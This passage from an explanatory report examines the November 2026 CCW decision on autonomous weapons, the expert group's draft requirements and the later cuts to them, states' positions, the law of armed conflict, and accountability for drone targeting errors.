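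An army can also field a weapon in stages. It could first use the defence at a remote base with no friendly aircraft or civilians nearby, then allow it in busier places as its record improves. That would bring some of the benefit sooner and limit the harm from a hidden fault. Fielding in stages would require units to report every wrong target and near miss, including embarrassing ones, and commanders to keep the weapon out of places where it hasn't been tested.

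## The United Nations talks: the Geneva decision of November 2026

Directive 3000.09 applies only to American forces, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Many governments hoped to start negotiating one in Geneva in November 2026. On 21 November, the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They left open whether it will be legally binding.

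The CCW dates from 1980. Its five protocols set rules on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and supporters of a treaty wanted a sixth. Member states decide by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) points out that a single great power can therefore prevent a decision. The states first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a formal expert group has met since 2017.

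### What the expert group's drafts required

From 2024 to 2026 the expert group held 30 days of formal meetings to work on a text that could form the basis of a treaty. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took part as an observer.

The drafts contained several technical requirements. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July 2026 draft required a weapon's targeting functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". It also required traceability, explainability, and testing in realistic and varied conditions. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS listed ways to keep a weapon under control, including limits on its targets, the duration and area of its mission, and the number of attacks it could make by itself. An engineer could check some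 of these requirements much more easily than others:

| Requirement in the drafts | What an engineer could check |
|---|---|
| Limits on duration, area and number of attacks | Whether the weapon stops when its clock, position estimate or counter reaches the limit |
| Timely deactivation | How often it obeys a stop signal, and what it does if jamming blocks the signal |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Whether its settings and weights are the same after a flight as before |
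| Reliability | Its error rates within a stated operating envelope |
| Predictability | How often trained operators correctly foresee what it will do in new situations |
| Traceability | Whether records link an attack to a software version, its settings and the people who approved them |
| Explainability | Whether explanations help people predict its errors |
| "Context-appropriate" human judgement and control | How many planted wrong targets a supervisor rejects, if a supervisor reviews targets at all |

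The word "adequately" does not give a number, so an engineer who measured that a weapon attacks the wrong object one time in 200 could not say whether it met the requirement.

### What the group cut in September

The group adopted its final report on 4 September. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of that last day revising it in private, according to Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a requirement to consider ethics, and a provision that people should review AI-identified targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch reported that traceability and explainability were also removed.

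The following week, states discussed the report at a meeting to prepare for the November conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of that meeting, France listed topics that were missing or needed more work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, technical details of testing, and accountability in practice. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human judgement and control.

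The final report kept the general requirement for control and human judgement, which Italy said people could exercise "directly or indirectly". In den Bosch said it also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. Engineers could test for that understanding only after someone decided which effects people need to foresee and how accurately.

The drafts had not set a measurable standard, so the cuts did not lower one. But supporters of "reliable" will now have to win agreement on the word again before anyone can discuss a numerical standard.

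### The night of 20 November

On 22 October, 50 states, including Ireland, Germany, France and Brazil, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. An Irish-led plan proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, as described in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to the legal news site Jurist.

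*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposal changed. Løvold favours a treaty and draws partly on conversations in the corridors.

| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", with the disputed words in square brackets |
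| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. But the change of verb may matter less than the removal of "protocol", "prohibitions" and "restrictions" from the mandate. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it produced a treaty five years later. That mandate specified a convention, however, and the committee could vote if it failed to reach consensus, whereas any state can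 still block the result in Geneva.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the decision "a significant step forward" in a statement (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Earlier mandates give this some support. In 2021 the states told the group to elaborate "possible measures" (United Nations, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Now they want the instrument itself. This is progress, but at this pace armies will probably have fielded many of these weapons long before the drafters finish.

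### Why states disagree

Austria told the September meeting that countries need clear, shared law and not "a myriad of national approaches", and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the open issues. Most supporters do not want to ban all autonomous weapons. The UN and the ICRC did not call for a total ban in their joint August appeal either, according to Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026).

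Russia told the same meeting that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but said each state should choose its own form. It also said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. That might be true of some weapons, but it depends on their error rates, and Russia has not published error rates for the drones it has tested over Ukrainian cities.

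The United States made a more technical argument, that states still needed to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs another review. It proposed a multi-year mandate, more meetings, expert subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It has objected to binding rules since at least 2021, when an American official proposed a non-binding code of conduct, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. Two years later the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiating a treaty despite "fundamental divergences" was "likely to fail".

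The United States has a point, because nobody has agreed how to measure predictability, and a hasty treaty could commit states to a bad test. But if the Post's account is right, American diplomats also removed the words that the technical work would have to define.

Türkiye and India also had reservations. Türkiye said in a formal statement on 4 September that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty, according to a United Nations machine transcript. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology.

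Løvold concludes that supporters will have to look outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and the United States and Russia joined neither treaty. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks between forums. A treaty outside the CCW could set strong rules sooner, but it would probably not bind the countries that make the most advanced weapons.

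### The law already in force

All sides accept that the law of armed conflict covers autonomous weapons. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and much of their content also binds states that never joined it:

- **Distinction:** armed forces may attack only combatants, civilians who are taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.
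- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions in attack:** they must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

Article 36 of the Protocol requires legal reviews of new weapons before they reach the battlefield. A reviewer has to consider whether a weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) stresses that these reviews are a legal duty for many states, not merely good practice. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Protocol. The United States and Türkiye are not, though American policy separately requires legal reviews. Türkiye put on record that it would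 review weapons only according to its own obligations.

Like Directive 3000.09, Article 36 sets no failure rate. It also does not specify tests or require states to publish their findings, and it leaves open whether a retrained recognition network counts as a new weapon. The December draft called for reviews of changes with "a significant impact" on targeting, but France and the United States considered this one of the unfinished topics.

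### A drone that has lost contact

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack any military truck in a marked area. Jamming cuts the link after five minutes, and the drone then chooses a truck by itself. This drone is autonomous under the expert group's characterization, even though a person chose the class of target.

To respect distinction, the commander needs to know how often the drone mistakes other vehicles for military trucks, and how many other vehicles are in the area. The legal idea of doubt also has to be expressed as a number, the score at which the drone attacks, and the law does not specify what score is enough.

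Some targets also change status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. Suppose that buses in the area are carrying soldiers at launch, that military use lasts two more hours on average, and that a bus is equally likely to return to civilian use at any moment. The chance that a given bus is still in military use after *t* hours is then:

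*P* = *e*^(−*t*/2)

This gives 92 percent after 10 minutes, 61 percent after an hour and 37 percent after two hours. Even a drone that recognised every bus perfectly would become more likely to hit a civilian one over time, because nobody could update it. A limit on duration reduces this risk. The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, whose status rarely changes. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly because soldiers can be wounded or surrender.

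Proportionality is harder to apply because the commander has to judge the attack before knowing where it will happen. Suppose the trucks spend nine-tenths of their time on empty roads and one-tenth beside a market, where a strike would probably kill ten civilians. At launch, the expected harm is:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 civilian death

The commander might reasonably think one death proportionate to the value of the truck, but ten deaths excessive. If the launch counts as the attack, the average number of deaths might make it lawful. If the drone's final dive counts as the attack, one attack in ten would be unlawful, and nobody would be in contact with the drone to stop it. The commander can avoid the problem by excluding the market from the permitted area.

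The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to meet. A drone could be programmed to abandon its mission whenever it loses contact, but this would remove much of its value, because armies want autonomy largely to keep drones working when jamming cuts the link. A commander who expects jamming knows at launch that cancelling may be impossible. The stronger reading of the law is that the commander must then choose a shorter mission, a smaller area or a different weapon, if any of these is feasible.

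### Who is responsible for a wrong target

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), by a lawyer based in the Netherlands, begins its case for new rules with a drone that kills someone unforeseeably while out of contact. The drone's commander is unlikely to face prosecution, because international criminal law generally requires intent tied to a specific attack. The expert group's report assigns no responsibility to the company that built the drone. The article also cites the ICRC's call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

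Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, has argued since 2013 that existing law is enough. On this view, a person who decides to launch an autonomous weapon remains responsible for how it is used, including for taking precautions. It is already unlawful for commanders to use a weapon where they know it cannot tell soldiers from civilians, whoever or whatever makes the final choice.

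The two positions overlap more than the dispute suggests. The ICRC itself says that banning the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit would be a way to put existing law into practice. The difficulty arises when a commander does not know how a weapon will behave. If tests showed that one attack in 12 would hit a civilian vehicle, a prosecutor could prove that the commander knew the risk. Without those tests, the commander could truthfully say that the error was a surprise. When the law relies on what commanders knew, an army can therefore benefit from not measuring its weapons' error rates.

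Schmitt's view is persuasive for weapons with known error rates, but it needs states to have a duty to establish those rates. Article 36 implies such a duty but does not specify how much testing is enough. A treaty could require states to measure error rates under the conditions in which the weapons will be used and report them to commanders. This would be a smaller change than a ban on unpredictable weapons, and compliance would be easier to check.

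The Zaporizhzhia strike, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses as an example, is not the best evidence of a legal gap. People sent the drone to a gas station, where software chose the exact tank to hit. Unless the station was serving the military, existing law already prohibited the attack, regardless of how the tank was chosen.

A state is also responsible for violations by its armed forces, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The supposed gap therefore mainly concerns criminal punishment, though victims still need evidence to bring any claim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that a jammed drone may leave no way to verify what it saw. An army could cheaply preserve part of that evidence by keeping a copy of each drone's software and launch settings on the ground, so that investigators could test the copy after a strike.
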